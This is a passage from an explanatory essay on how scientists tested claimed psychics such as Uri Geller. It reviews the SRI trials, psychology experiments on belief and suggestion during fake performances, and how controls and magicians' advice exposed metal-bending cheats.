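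Hyman (1977), in *Psychics and Scientists*, describes the same test from notes he made that day. Van de Castle had brought a picture cut from a magazine. Geller said he would prefer a drawing by Van de Castle, so Van de Castle copied the picture from memory and put the copy and the original in separate envelopes. Geller tried twice with Lawrence and failed both times. He then spent half an hour alone in a room with Van de Castle, who at Geller's suggestion kept his eyes shut and his hands over them. Van de Castle had an elbow on the envelope containing his copy, but admitted that the other envelope might have been out of his possession. When the two men came out, someone had already opened both envelopes, so nobody could check them for tampering. Geller's drawing looked more like the magazine picture, which was in the unguarded envelope, than the copy.

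Nobody saw Geller open that envelope, but he clearly had an opportunity. Van de Castle's precautions resemble those of Davey's sitters, who also felt sure they had kept hold of the slates.

Targ and Puthoff reply that Hyman saw only experiments that he and his colleagues had run themselves, and that these are unrelated to the trials in *Nature*. They also point out that he described Geller's eyes as blue when they are dark brown, which is a fair point because critics can misobserve too. But they called the Van de Castle test well controlled, and if Hyman's account is even roughly right, readers cannot safely rely on their description of other tests as controlled.

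Hyman explains why skill in one science may not carry over to testing psychics. When a laser physicist says that an experiment was controlled, other laser physicists know what he has done, because the field has standard instruments and procedures and long experience of what goes wrong. No such standards existed for testing someone who claims to read minds. Hyman adds that training in conjuring does not guarantee that a scientist won't be fooled either; Targ was an amateur magician.

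### How Geller might have learned the targets

The most plausible suggestion involves Geller's friend Shipi Shtrang, who travelled with him. Targ and Puthoff insist that Shtrang was never in a position to see a target before or during a trial, and that they kept silent near the drawings. Martin Gardner, in a 1977 review for The New York Review of Books, relies on a different account from the journalist John Wilhelm, who had interviewed the experimenters at length. According to Wilhelm, Shtrang sometimes sat unwatched at a desk just outside the room where Targ and his assistant Jean Mayo prepared the drawings and often talked about them. Puthoff told Wilhelm that the experimenters wanted to see whether Geller did better with Shtrang around, in case Shtrang worked as a "psychotronic amplifier".

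Shtrang's sister Hannah was at SRI too. She later told an Israeli journalist that she and her brother used to secretly signal to Geller during his shows in Israel. Gardner also complains that the *Nature* paper does not mention the many other people who came and went during the tests, some just to watch.

If Wilhelm is right, Shtrang had a chance to hear about some of the targets. He would still have had to get the information to Geller inside a steel room, and nobody reported seeing or hearing a signal. Even if the story about Israel is true, the claim that Shtrang helped in the SRI trials is conjecture.

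Geller might also have overheard something himself. In *Nature*, Targ and Puthoff describe a one-way audio monitor that carried sound only out of the steel room, but in their later book *Mind-Reach* they describe an intercom through which Geller could hear them whenever they pressed a switch. The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann argued that this could have let him listen to the experimenters. In the first trial the dictionary word was "fuse" and Mayo drew a firecracker. Soon after the experimenters told Geller they were ready, he announced a cylinder with noise coming out of it. Someone who had overheard a word or two might say that, although Targ and Puthoff take such responses as a sign that telepathy conveys meaning rather than exact shapes. Whether Geller ever heard a clue through the intercom is conjecture.

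The other proposals for the published trials have less support.

| Proposed method | What Targ and Puthoff say | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Geller had a radio receiver in a tooth. The journalist Joseph Hanlon suggested this because Geller's sponsor, Andrija Puharich, held patents in medical electronics. | They allowed no one near the target who could transmit it. A dentist who examined Geller in 1974 found no implants or fillings. | Conjectured, and unlikely |
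| He looked out through a cable hole in the wall of the steel room, as Marks and Kammann and Randi proposed. | They examined the room in detail and found no leak. | Conjectured |
| He peeked into the box with the die. | He had no opportunity. | Conjectured |
| The experimenters picked a lucky run from hundreds of throws. Randi took this from Wilhelm's reporting. | They made ten throws and reported them all. | Conjectured |

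Peeking in the die test is harder to dismiss than the table suggests. In a test with an object hidden in one of ten film cans, Targ and Puthoff counted it as a miss if Geller touched a can or even the table the cans were on. Their descriptions of the die test mention no such rule.

Randi was too confident about several of these points. When a California radio interviewer pressed him about Shtrang, he admitted he did not know what had happened at SRI. According to Psi Encyclopedia, the writer D. Scott Rogo later checked Randi's account of the SRI research with two people involved, including the cameraman Zev Pressman, and neither supported it.

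Marks and Kammann did more to test their ideas. In *Investigating the Paranormal*, Marks reports that people who claimed no psychic ability could draw the contents of sealed, apparently opaque envelopes as well as Geller could. This shows that ordinary methods can produce one of his effects, but Geller never handled the target drawings in the experiments reported in *Nature*.

The same *Nature* paper described trials of "remote viewing", in which a former police commissioner named Pat Price tried to describe places that the experimenters were visiting. Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, criticised this work because the transcripts given to the judges contained clues, such as references to earlier trials, that could help them put the descriptions in order. Targ, Puthoff and a colleague answered that the results held up when a new judge used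 transcripts without the clues, and the argument continued for years. Although the dispute concerns Price and not Geller, it shows that a judge can match every item correctly for reasons unrelated to psychic powers.

### Why a possible trick matters

Nobody has shown that Geller cheated in the trials that *Nature* published. No witness reported seeing him cheat, and he has never admitted it. He told Targ and Puthoff that telepathy was the least of his gifts and that anyone could do it, and he attributed his powers to an extraterrestrial intelligence called Spectra. In the 1980s he unsuccessfully sued Randi and the sceptics' organisation behind the *Skeptical Inquirer* for libel, though he later called Randi "my most influential and important publicist".

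The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel argued that an experiment whose results could have come from a trick is unsatisfactory as proof of ESP, whether or not anyone used the trick. Targ and Puthoff object that this criticism could be made of any experiment in any science, and that it seems damaging only to people who have already decided that ESP is impossible.

Yet the SRI experimenters followed Hansel's rule themselves. During the 1972 visit, Geller deflected a compass needle while cameras filmed his hands from above and below, and they checked him for magnets before and afterwards. They later found that a piece of metal too small for their detector could move the needle in the same way. Although they had no evidence that Geller had used one, they declared the experiment inconclusive. Massey also accepted the rule. He wrote that if the whole thing might be a skilful trick, the testimony was "scarcely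 worth adducing at all", and that critics did not have to explain exactly how the trick worked. Both sides therefore accept the rule but disagree about whether the experimenters had ruled out every opportunity for trickery.

A result favours one explanation over another to the extent that it is more likely if the first is true than if the second is. Ten correct matches are millions of times more likely if Geller was psychic than if he was guessing. But they are about as likely if he found out the targets by ordinary means as if he was psychic, so they give almost no reason to prefer the psychic explanation to that one.

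Hardly anyone begins there, because people have caught many psychic claimants cheating and have never established a psychic power. *Uri Geller*, a 1974 editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, used David Hume's argument against miracles to defend a psychology professor who had refused to watch Geller bend spoons on television. Massey had called Hume's argument a "monstrous fallacy". The case against the SRI results does not depend on Hume's argument. A critic who watches the programme and takes telepathy seriously can still see that the experiment does not distinguish telepathy from leaked information.

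For the same reason, imitations like Randi's matter even though they do not prove that anyone cheated. But an imitation has to work under similar conditions, and nobody has reproduced the ten drawings under the conditions Targ and Puthoff describe.

Their complaint about Hansel is fair against a critic who says only that there must have been some trick, because no experimenter could answer that. A critic should be able to point to a specific way to cheat, such as a string that Slade might have swapped or a two-way intercom. In most sciences, suspicion of fraud also fades when other laboratories get the same result with their own equipment. The SRI results depended on Geller, so people with no stake in the first tests needed to examine him. The magazine *New Scientist* set up a panel to do that, and Geller reportedly agreed to take part, but he did not turn up.

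## Experiments on who sees through a trick

Nobody knows for certain how the knots got into Zöllner's string or how Geller knew about the grapes. But psychologists who hire their own magician know how he does the trick, and they can choose who watches it and what the audience hears about him beforehand.

Such experiments can help separate explanations that overlap in the historical cases. Phillips knew little about conjuring, had a long-standing interest in psychic powers and was often looking the wrong way at the crucial moment. Any of these might have been enough to fool him.

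### A magician introduced as a psychic

Many later studies of belief follow an experiment that Benassi, Singer and Reynolds described in *Occult belief* (1980). A magician performed simple tricks in a classroom. The researchers introduced him to some students as a magician and to others as a psychic, then scored the students' written comments. According to *Magic Performances* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), the psychic introduction produced more psychic explanations, but more than half of the students in both groups considered such an explanation.

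*Sacred Texts Esoteric & Occult Mysteries*, on neonvagabond.xyz, appears to describe the same experiment and reports that about two-thirds of each group believed the performer was psychic. In a follow-up, the experimenter stressed that the performer was definitely a magician, but 58% still thought he was psychic. Wallace had reacted to Davey in much the same way.

Scot Morris described a similar classroom demonstration in the Skeptical Inquirer that year. In one trick his performer, Steve, looked at a playing card and told the students whom to ask for. The name was a code that identified the card to his partner ("Mr. David" meant the four of diamonds). In another, Steve seemed to read questions inside sealed envelopes. A student accomplice had written a question that Steve already knew, and the accomplice's envelope was at the bottom of the pile. Steve recited that question while holding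 the top envelope, then opened the envelope as if to check the wording. He was actually reading another student's question, which he then pretended to receive from the next envelope. Morris reports that no student ever openly doubted that this was real ESP, though some may have suspected a trick and kept quiet.

In *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation* (2015), Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn got a much more sceptical response from 91 psychology students at Goldsmiths in London. A volunteer wrote the names of five living people and one dead person on slips of paper, and the magician stood a lit candle on each slip. The volunteer blew the candles out, and about 20 seconds later the one on the dead person's name relit itself. Some students had read that the performer was a psychic who had astonished well-known scientists, and the others had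 read that he was a professional magician.

On a scale from 1 to 7, students who had read that he was psychic rated a psychic explanation 2.82 on average, compared with 2.11 for the others. Both groups rated trickery higher, at 5.02 and 5.89 respectively. The introduction affected the ratings, but most students did not believe it. They had just come from a lecture on the science of magic, which may have made them more suspicious.

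Lesaffre and colleagues then tried stronger performances in three more Goldsmiths classes, with 261 students in the final analysis. One class of 49 saw card tricks and a key that seemed to move by thought. The other two, with 89 and 123 students, saw a magician guess colours on a die, making some deliberate mistakes to seem more genuine. He then pretended to contact a dead relative of a young woman in the audience. She was secretly working with him and appeared more and more upset as he got details right.

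The fake medium raised the ratings for psychic explanations by about one point, but it made no difference whether students had read that he was a psychic or a magician. Many students seem to have been confused, since 96 of the 261 agreed to some extent both that the performance was psychic and that it was ordinary trickery. The lecturer may have added to the confusion by telling all of them, before they opened their booklets, that the performer had passed most of the department's preliminary tests for psychic ability. However, the 2015 students had heard almost the same speech, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

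In *Talking to the dead in the classroom* (2020), Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues showed a similar séance to 419 students in Switzerland, with no group assigned to hear that it was a trick. On the rating scales, about 65% gave a psychic explanation, a tenth chose trickery, and a quarter accepted neither. These ratings overstate how convinced the students were. Of the 385 who described their opinions in their own words, only 120 wrote clearly of a psychic event and 60 of a trick, while 167 expressed doubts.

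Students who already believed in the paranormal were more likely to accept the psychic explanation. The correlation was 0.48 in the 2015 study and 0.45 across the three classes in 2018, so earlier belief accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. A single performance did little to change people's general beliefs, though in Switzerland belief in spirits rose somewhat after the séance.

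A trick can also make a false scientific explanation more believable. *Magic makes you believe, even if you know it's a trick*, from Goldsmiths, University of London, describes an experiment in which a performer identified which hand held a coin and claimed to do it by reading tiny facial expressions and muscle movements. The 90 students became more inclined to believe in such skills, whether they thought he was a magician or a psychologist.

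### Suggestions in the dark

These experiments measured what people concluded from a performance. Richard Wiseman, whom Randi had named as one of the few people who are both scientists and magicians, also tested whether viewers could correctly report what had happened.

Wiseman, Greening and Smith, in *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room*, describe fake séances at two conventions for people interested in strange phenomena. About 25 people at a time sat in a dark room around objects coated with luminous paint and tried to move them by thought. A hidden assistant moved some of the objects with a long stick. The person leading the séance made false remarks about some objects, such as "the table's lifting up now", and said nothing about how other objects were behaving. Two weeks later the sitters answered a questionnaire.

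| Object and year | What it did | What the leader suggested | Sitters who reported it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, 1996 | Stayed still | It was rising | 31% |
| Handbell, 1996 | Stayed still | Nothing | 10% |
| Handbell, 1999 | Stayed still | It was moving | 11% |
| Tambourine, 1999 | Stayed still | Nothing | 10% |
| Slate, 1999 | Moved two inches | It was not moving | 86% |
| Candlestick, 1999 | Moved two inches | Nothing | 9% |

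The 1996 results seem to show that a few words can make people report that a table moved when an infrared camera confirmed it had stayed still. But the same method had almost no effect when it was used with a handbell in 1999. The slate result is much more dramatic, though the sitters may have found the candlestick easier to see. Technical problems also prevented the researchers from filming in 1999. Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that suggestion can work in a séance, but not that it works reliably.

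Wiseman and colleagues conclude that believers were more open to suggestion when it agreed with their beliefs, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In 1996, 36% of believers and 33% of disbelievers said that the table had moved. The groups differed more in how many said that it had not moved (31% of believers and 51% of disbelievers) and how many were unsure (33% and 15%). In 1999, only seven believers and four disbelievers were wrong about the bell.

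Belief made a much larger difference to how people interpreted the evening. In 1996, 40% of believers thought they had witnessed something paranormal, compared with 3% of disbelievers. The figures in 1999 were 24% and 3%. Disbelievers could apparently misreport the movement of a table almost as easily as believers and still assume it was a trick.

### A key that went on bending

Wiseman and Greening (2005), in *'It's still bending'*, showed people a video of a magician posing as a psychic, who bent a key by sleight of hand and put it on a table. Some viewers then heard him say that the key was still bending, although it was not. In the two experiments, 39% and 37% of those who heard this reported that the key had gone on bending. Hardly anyone who saw the video without the remark reported this.

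*Magic and memory* (Wilson and French, 2014) reports that in the later of these experiments, people who reported the extra bending were more confident than those who got it right, and less likely to remember hearing the remark. A person who has forgotten the remark has no obvious reason to distrust their memory of the bending.

Wilson and French showed the same video to 180 students and college employees, but had some of them discuss it with a supposed fellow participant who was working for the researchers before reporting what they saw. Among people who did not discuss the video, ten of the 30 who heard the remark reported that the key went on bending, compared with none of the 30 who did not hear it. When the fake participant insisted that the key had gone on bending, 60% of those who had heard the remark agreed, as did 40% of those who had not. When the fake participant denied this, the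 share fell to 23% among people who had heard the remark.

The Y. family probably came to agree about Davey and the bookcase in a similar way. Investigators trust a story more when several witnesses tell it, but this makes sense only if the witnesses have not already discussed it with each other.

Wilson and French acknowledge that a questionnaire cannot show whether the viewers perceived the key as bending, later remembered it bending, or only said it bent to be agreeable. The effect on someone reading the report of a test is the same in all three cases, because the report describes something that did not happen.

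This time more believers than disbelievers reported the extra bending (38% against 17%). Wiseman and Greening had found no such difference with the same video, perhaps because they used a different questionnaire to measure belief. As in the séances, belief had a stronger effect on how people explained the event than on whether they reported it. Among those who thought the key had gone on bending, 13 of 33 believers called the demonstration paranormal, compared with one of 16 disbelievers.

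Wilson and French also describe an earlier study in which believers tended to remember fewer details of fake psychic performances, especially details that would have revealed the sleight of hand. If that is right, an investigator who hopes to find psychic powers may forget the evidence of a trick.

### Experts and the gorilla

People can also miss something because they are busy with another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count passes in a basketball video, and many do not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

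Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tried a version of this on 24 experienced radiologists in 2013. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how the radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Each set contained 100 to 500 images. In the last set, the researchers had inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

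The radiologists were doing what the researchers had asked, and the gorilla in the lung images had no medical significance. The result is worrying mainly because they missed it despite their training and despite looking in the right place. Phillips had a similar difficulty if he was concentrating on his measurements while Edwards picked up a key.

Studies comparing experts with beginners give mixed results on whether expertise helps. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, a study of people who monitor security cameras, cites an experiment in which people who had played basketball for more than ten years noticed the gorilla in the game more often than novices did. It also cites the lung-scan study, which included untrained observers, as a sign that experience may reduce the problem somewhat. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, 58% of police trainees and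 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun.

Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found the opposite with fingerprints. They hid a picture of a gorilla in a print that professional analysts and novices were trying to match, and the analysts were more likely than the novices to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen suggest that this is because experts have learned to ignore whatever does not help with the match. An experienced physicist might ignore a visitor's chatter about bad vibrations for the same reason, even though such chatter was part of the trick in Project Alpha.

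*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 people. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The novices' odds of missing it were 1.33 times the experts', with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with a worthwhile benefit from expertise, no benefit, or a slight disadvantage. Experts did not do noticeably better when the object was related to their field.

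These studies are fairly good evidence that expertise does not reliably keep people from overlooking things, but they are weaker evidence about magic. The gorilla was not timed to appear when the radiologist looked away, and nobody in the studies was trying to work out how a deception was done. A magician can choose the moment and adjust to the person watching, which probably makes a trick harder to notice. But an investigator who expects a trick may look for things that a radiologist has no reason to consider.

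### What magicians know about their audiences

Some psychologists have suggested that magicians understand the mind unusually well, since every show lets them find out what fools people. One paper proposed that a magician's grasp of how a spectator thinks "can surpass that of the cognitive scientist". Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole (2025) tested this idea in *Expertise in magicians* by surveying 197 magicians, who had performed for an average of 26.5 years, and 87 people with no experience of magic.

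The magicians mostly judged their tricks by watching the audience react. They seldom used questionnaires or focus groups, so they would have had little chance to discover when spectators were impressed for a different reason than they assumed. They were fairly good at guessing which secret methods the public had heard of, though they underestimated how many people know about invisible thread.

The magicians did much worse when Kuhn and colleagues asked about a mind-reading trick in which a spectator thinks of a number and the magician names it. The range of numbers could be 1 to 4, 1 to 10, and so on, up to any number at all. The magicians predicted that audiences would be more impressed by larger ranges, because a lucky guess becomes less likely. But in an earlier experiment, people who watched a video of the trick were about equally impressed whatever the range. Kuhn and colleagues think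 viewers assumed that the magician was using some technique rather than guessing, and that a technique could work as well for a thousand numbers as for four.

The comparison may exaggerate the magicians' mistake. They imagined the trick and apparently rated all six versions together, which makes the range hard to ignore, while each viewer seems to have seen only one version. Still, other research also suggests that magicians can misjudge what makes a trick work. They are very good at predicting how often people will pick a card that the performer has placed in a convenient position, but less good at explaining the criss-cross force. In this trick, a spectator cuts the deck, the magician lays one half across the other, and after a pause the spectator takes what seems to be the card at the cut but is really the original top card. Magicians rated the pause as the most important part of the trick,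 but experiments found that it made no difference.

Performers can see how often a card trick works, but cannot easily tell why. Kuhn and colleagues therefore reject the claim that magicians have special insight into the mind. Their results do not count against Randi's more practical claim that a magician knows how people cheat, because magicians in the survey had to predict what audiences would think or enjoy and were never asked to catch a cheat. Someone can know that an envelope with two staple holes is easy to open and reseal without having a correct theory of attention.

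Knowing how to cheat does not necessarily make people sceptical. In *Skepchick Guest Article #1*, Wiseman reports a survey of more than 400 magicians in which a quarter believed in telepathy, precognition (seeing the future) or psychokinesis. He puts the figure for the general public at nearly half. A laboratory could therefore still hire an experienced magician who is also a believer.

### Ignorance, belief and distraction

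The three explanations for Phillips's mistake lead to different predictions. If he was fooled because he knew too little about conjuring, a short lesson in key-bending should have helped him, even if he still hoped for a miracle. If hope was the problem, a sceptical physicist who knew no more about magic should have done better. If he was merely distracted, a magician with the same measurements to make might have missed the trick too, and anyone might catch it on a second viewing.

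Kuhn and colleagues cite experiments in which people were much more likely to detect a trick that relied on inattentional blindness after seeing it again. This supports the old rule that a magician should never repeat a trick for the same audience, but the rule does not hold for all tricks. A hollow half-ball can look like a whole ball from the front even to people who know it is hollow. Their knowledge helps them reason about what they see but does not change how it looks.

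Belief has the clearest effect on how people explain a performance, and a smaller, less consistent effect on what they report seeing. A sceptic may therefore make a sound judgement about psychic powers but still describe the test conditions poorly. If Phillips had doubted the two young men from the beginning, he would probably not have told a newspaper that he had been 80 percent sure of them, but he might still have written that Edwards never touched the keys.

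Researchers have tested the value of conjuring knowledge much less directly. The best evidence still comes from anecdotes, such as those about the professional conjuror who could not explain Davey's slates and the Syracuse audience that had just seen Randi's tape.

None of these experiments used a conjuring trick to deceive a group of scientists. Lesaffre and colleagues write that Benassi's subjects included scientists, and Mohr and colleagues cite the study as showing that scientists can be fooled, but both papers describe a classroom performance. The radiologists and fingerprint analysts were experts, but they were shown an irrelevant picture rather than someone trying to deceive them. None of the studies asked magicians, scientists and other people to detect the same trick.

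Such an experiment would not be very difficult. Researchers could measure how strongly physicists, magicians and people who are neither believe in psychic powers, then show them a film of a magician secretly bending a key. Some viewers in each group could learn the method first, and some could take a measurement while they watched. The researchers should ask everyone both whether the magician touched the key and whether he was psychic, because a person can correctly conclude that he wasn't psychic but wrongly believe that he never touched the key.

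## Which controls stopped the tricks, and what magicians can contribute

If researchers can design a test that doesn't rely on anyone spotting a secretly bent key, it doesn't matter whether physicists or magicians are better at spotting one. Some researchers did this with simple precautions, while others made precise measurements that had little to do with how a person would cheat.

### Behind the mirror at Bath

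In 1975 the sociologist Harry Collins and the physicist Brian Pamplin published a study in *Nature* of six children who claimed to bend metal by thought. They had asked Randi for a protocol. In a laboratory at the University of Bath, each child held a spoon in a prescribed way in front of a video camera. The camera also filmed a clock, and in later sessions a candle flame, so any cut in the tape would show. Other members of the team watched through a one-way mirror. Isaacs (1984), in *Some Aspects of Performance at a Psychokinetic Task*, describes the study in detail, though he believed in psychokinesis and thought little of the experiment.

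The team discovered the cheating by accident, when an investigator left the room and the people behind the mirror saw a child bend the spoon by hand. Collins and Pamplin then told the supervisor to stop paying close attention after a while. Five of the six children cheated. They put the spoon under a heel and pulled on the other end, pushed it against the furniture, or used both hands where they thought nobody could see. Even when the experimenters told them about a camera behind the mirror, they cheated once the supervisor had gone.

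Isaacs objects that the conditions would have inhibited any real power. The mirror worked only if the room was very bright, and the children were the sole centre of attention, with a stranger, in an unfamiliar place. He concludes that children under such pressure may cheat if they think nobody is watching properly. This is a reasonable explanation of why no spoon bent by thought, but a researcher who relaxes the conditions to encourage the power also gives the child a chance to cheat. His stronger point is that Randi had credited such children with ingenious methods, whereas the methods seen here were crude.

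### The Edinburgh cube

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh tested a 17-year-old boy they called Tim in much friendlier conditions. Delanoy's *Work with a Fraudulent PK Metal-Bending Subject* describes 20 sessions with him, about 60 hours in all, over seven and a half months in 1983 and 1984. Tim was bright and cooperative, and said he had been bending cutlery since he was four. He produced many effects when the controls were loose and none when they were tight. The researchers liked him, so it is hard to attribute his failures to their hostility.

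At one stage Tim worked at home on a piece of metal inside a sealed cube. Krippner's review of Storm and Phillips quotes Delanoy's account of what followed. The metal had apparently bent, and the Edinburgh researchers could find no obvious sign of tampering. They sent the cube to Randi, who told them that someone had definitely taken it apart and put it back together. When they looked again, they could see how. Randi then secured an identical cube against tampering and sent a second protected object of his own. Tim never bent either.

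Randi knew what a reassembled cube looks like and told the researchers by post, after which they could recognize one themselves. He also made and mailed them an object that they could safely hand to Tim and that took less skill to inspect afterwards.

As evidence of fraud mounted, the team filmed Tim with a hidden camera and caught him cheating blatantly. He denied it, and the work stopped. Several months later he confessed that he was a practising magician who had wanted to see whether a magician could pass as a psychic in a laboratory.

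In the months before the confession, Delanoy still wondered whether Tim had some real ability and had cheated out of frustration. Looking back, she found this surprising, since she had film of him cheating and no good evidence of PK. She explains that she liked Tim, who travelled a long way to help her, and that she wanted his claims to be true because a subject who could produce PK on demand would have been so valuable.

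Her feelings did not damage the results, because the team had decided to accept only evidence from thoroughly controlled conditions. Phillips had also trusted his subjects, but he reported what they did in the loosely controlled sessions. Such a rule is a more dependable safeguard than resolving to be sceptical, since a researcher can follow it even while hoping the psychic claims are true.

### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

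John Taylor, a mathematical physicist at King's College London, also gave children sealed containers to take home. He put an aluminium strip in a clear plastic tube, closed the ends with rubber bungs, ran screws through the bungs and covered the screw heads with marked wax. A 15-year-old boy brought his tube back within seven hours. It appeared untouched, but the strip inside was bent into an S. Randi said he could pull out a bung without disturbing the screws. Taylor replied that Randi had broken the tube when he tried it on television. Whoever was right, the boy had hours alone with the tube and did not have to succeed on camera.

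According to Isaacs, Taylor's early publications contain several unambiguous claims to have watched metal bend or break. An article in the Skeptical Inquirer is therefore unfair to him when it reports that he never saw anything bend. The article also reports that he called the failure of objects to bend while he watched the "shyness effect".

In one of those tests Taylor laid a brass strip on the pan of a letter balance and asked Geller to stroke it. The strip bent upwards by 10 degrees, while a chart recorder registered no more than 20 grams of downward force. This rules out bending the strip by pressing hard on the pan, but not lifting it off for a moment or bending it beforehand. Taylor later consulted Randi and trained video cameras on the balance. After that, nobody could bend a strip on it, including Geller, who tried for an hour. Taylor had by then become a sceptic. Isaacs points out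 that Geller might have had other reasons for refusing further tests, but the cameras are the most obvious difference between the two sets of tests.

Hasted's group weighed the keys to within a fifth of a milligram before and after Geller handled them. Isaacs notes that this would have detected a substituted key or the use of chemicals. But bending a key by hand, the simplest method, doesn't change its weight, so the experimenters could detect it only by watching.

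Some controls work even when the experimenter has not guessed the method of deception. The journalist Wendy Grossman describes one in Times Higher Education. She and four other sceptics agreed to test a psychic called Shirley at University College London for a television documentary. She wrote down five personal facts at home and sealed them in a foil-lined envelope. She then made a drawing alone in a bathroom stall, sealed that up too, and put both envelopes in her boot. Shirley failed every test but announced that he had passed. Within hours the sceptics learned that he was Marc Wootton, a comedian recording a BBC series.

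Grossman had prepared for a magician, but the man she met did no tricks. Her precautions would have stopped most magicians anyway, because she kept the drawing in her boot and they would have had to get at it before they could copy it.

### When almost anything counts as success

Sealing targets in envelopes does not protect a test if the performer can decide afterwards what he was trying to do. *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (Diaconis, 1978) gives the classic example. In May 1972 Persi Diaconis, a Stanford statistician and former professional magician, watched a young man called B.D. perform for members of Harvard's psychology department. Onlookers shuffled a red deck and a blue deck and named two cards, the ace of spades and the three of hearts. They then turned over the top cards of both decks together, pair after pair, until the three of hearts appeared in the red deck. B.D. shouted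 "Fourteen", and the fourteenth card down in the blue deck was also the three of hearts.

The chance of this card being in that place was roughly one in forty. But B.D. had not said what he was going to do, so other outcomes would also have seemed remarkable, such as both threes turning up together, both aces, or an ace in one deck with a three in the other. After he called fourteen, finding the card in fifteenth place would have done nearly as well, as would finding the ace of spades in either place. The three of diamonds would have been "close". Diaconis calculated that B.D. had better than one chance in eight of some such success. B.D. did many demonstrations of this kind, and the audience was sympathetic when they failed.

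Multiple end points make it more likely that a test will produce a "success" by luck. Suppose an audience would be impressed by any of ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of happening by luck. The chance that none happens is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one "success". A researcher can prevent this by naming one outcome in advance. If all ten are interesting, she can instead require each to have less than a one in 200 chance of happening by luck, which brings the overall chance of a false success back to about 5%.

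An unexpected pattern in old data may still be worth following up. The British researcher S. G. Soal found nothing in his card-guessing results until he noticed, years later, that one subject seemed to be naming the card two places further down the deck. He stated this as a hypothesis, collected new data, and found the same pattern. Diaconis thinks this was a fair way to proceed. The new data did not settle the matter, because critics have also claimed that Soal's records were unreliable, and stating a hypothesis in advance does not protect against unreliable records.

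Experimenters can also get the chance score wrong. A guesser averages five hits by chance with the 25-card ESP deck. If the experimenter shows her each card after she guesses, she can keep count of what is left and average 8.65, with no psychic power and no cheating. Even if she learns only whether each guess was right, the best strategy averages 6.63.

B.D. combined luck with trickery. Diaconis saw him glance at the bottom card and cut the deck so that he knew where that card had gone. When an onlooker put a chosen card back, B.D. silently counted the distance between the two cards. He then named the card he had glimpsed, as if at random, and asked someone for a small number. It didn't match his count, so he ignored it and asked someone else, who gave the right number. An observer counted down that many cards from the named card and found the chosen one.

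About ten psychology faculty members and five graduate students watched the test. Afterwards they could not remember exactly who had thought of the number and who had picked the card, and they confused the test with earlier ones. Diaconis calls this kind of deception the "bundle of sticks". A magician repeats an effect by different methods, and the spectator rules out each method because it could not have worked on some other occasion. An experimenter who blocks peeking in one trial and miscounting in the next may therefore think she has ruled out both, even though she never blocked them at the same time.

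### How good do the controls have to be?

Here is an illustrative calculation, with invented numbers. Imagine a million people who claim psychic powers. One of them really has such a power, and one in ten, or 100,000, will cheat. The laboratory's controls stop 99 cheats out of every 100. This sounds impressive, but 1,000 cheats still get through along with the one real psychic, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a successful claimant is a cheat. A real power becomes as likely as cheating only if a cheat would pass the controls once in 100,000 tries:

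1/1,000,000 = 1/10 × 1/100,000

The sum is generous to the psychic, because it assumes that a real one always passes and that nobody ever passes by luck.

Someone who finds psychic powers more plausible will start with a higher estimate of how many claimants are genuine. If one in a hundred is genuine, controls that stop nine cheats in ten are enough to make the odds even. Much of the disagreement over experiments like those at SRI comes from these different starting estimates, so describing the steel room cannot resolve it.

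The proportion of cheats is just as uncertain. George Hansen is a parapsychologist who, according to Psi Encyclopedia, also belongs to a magicians' society. In a 1990 review of cheating by subjects, quoted in Kook Science's *List of the difficulties in Parapsychology Research*, he writes that attempted trickery is "virtually certain" in some research programmes and "unthinkable" in others. A student who guesses cards once, anonymously, has little reason to cheat. But in *Prominent "Psychics"* (2001), Hansen finds that nearly all the best-known psychics of the past 150 years have been accused of trickery. An estimate of one in ten is probably far too low for famous metal-benders.

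Repeating a test does little to catch cheats if the controls still have the same gap. Suppose the laboratory invites all its successful claimants back. The 1,000 cheats among them knew a way past the controls, and if those controls have not changed, perhaps nine in ten will get through again. A different laboratory, whose controls also stop 99 cheats in 100 but have unrelated weaknesses, would stop nearly all of them.

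| Tests passed | Cheats left for each real psychic, same gap every time | Cheats left, unrelated gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 10 |
| 3 | 810 | 0.1 |

A claimant who succeeds in three tests with the same gap in their controls is still almost certainly a cheat. If Geller could hear through the intercom for one drawing, for example, he could probably hear through it for the others. He is ten times as likely to be genuine if the three tests had unrelated gaps, even though the results would be equally unlikely by chance in both cases.

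Two laboratories' controls usually have related gaps, because researchers copy each other's methods and are unaware of the same tricks. This is a good reason to bring in someone with different training, such as a magician.

### A magician beforehand or a magician in the room

At its 1983 convention, the Parapsychological Association asked psychokinesis researchers either to have a magician present or to consult one. These are different jobs, and Collins and Martin Gardner were arguing that summer about which one mattered.

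In a *New Scientist* article that Phillips summarises in Storm and Phillips, Collins suggested that experimenters draw up a strict protocol and challenge magicians to produce the effect under it. He saw no need for a magician to attend the experiment itself, and thought that requiring one would hold up research too much. Collins had no special wish to debunk psychics. Bourke explains in *Radical physics* that Collins and Trevor Pinch thought science had no independent criteria for judging whether any claim, paranormal or not, was true.

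Before he replied in the *Skeptical Inquirer*, Gardner had described in The New York Review of Books the controls he wanted. He was discussing Jean-Pierre Girard, a French magician who had begun to present himself as a psychic. Gardner wrote that a well-informed magician should design the test of such a person, "with that magician there as an observer". He added that Girard had failed every time researchers followed this procedure.

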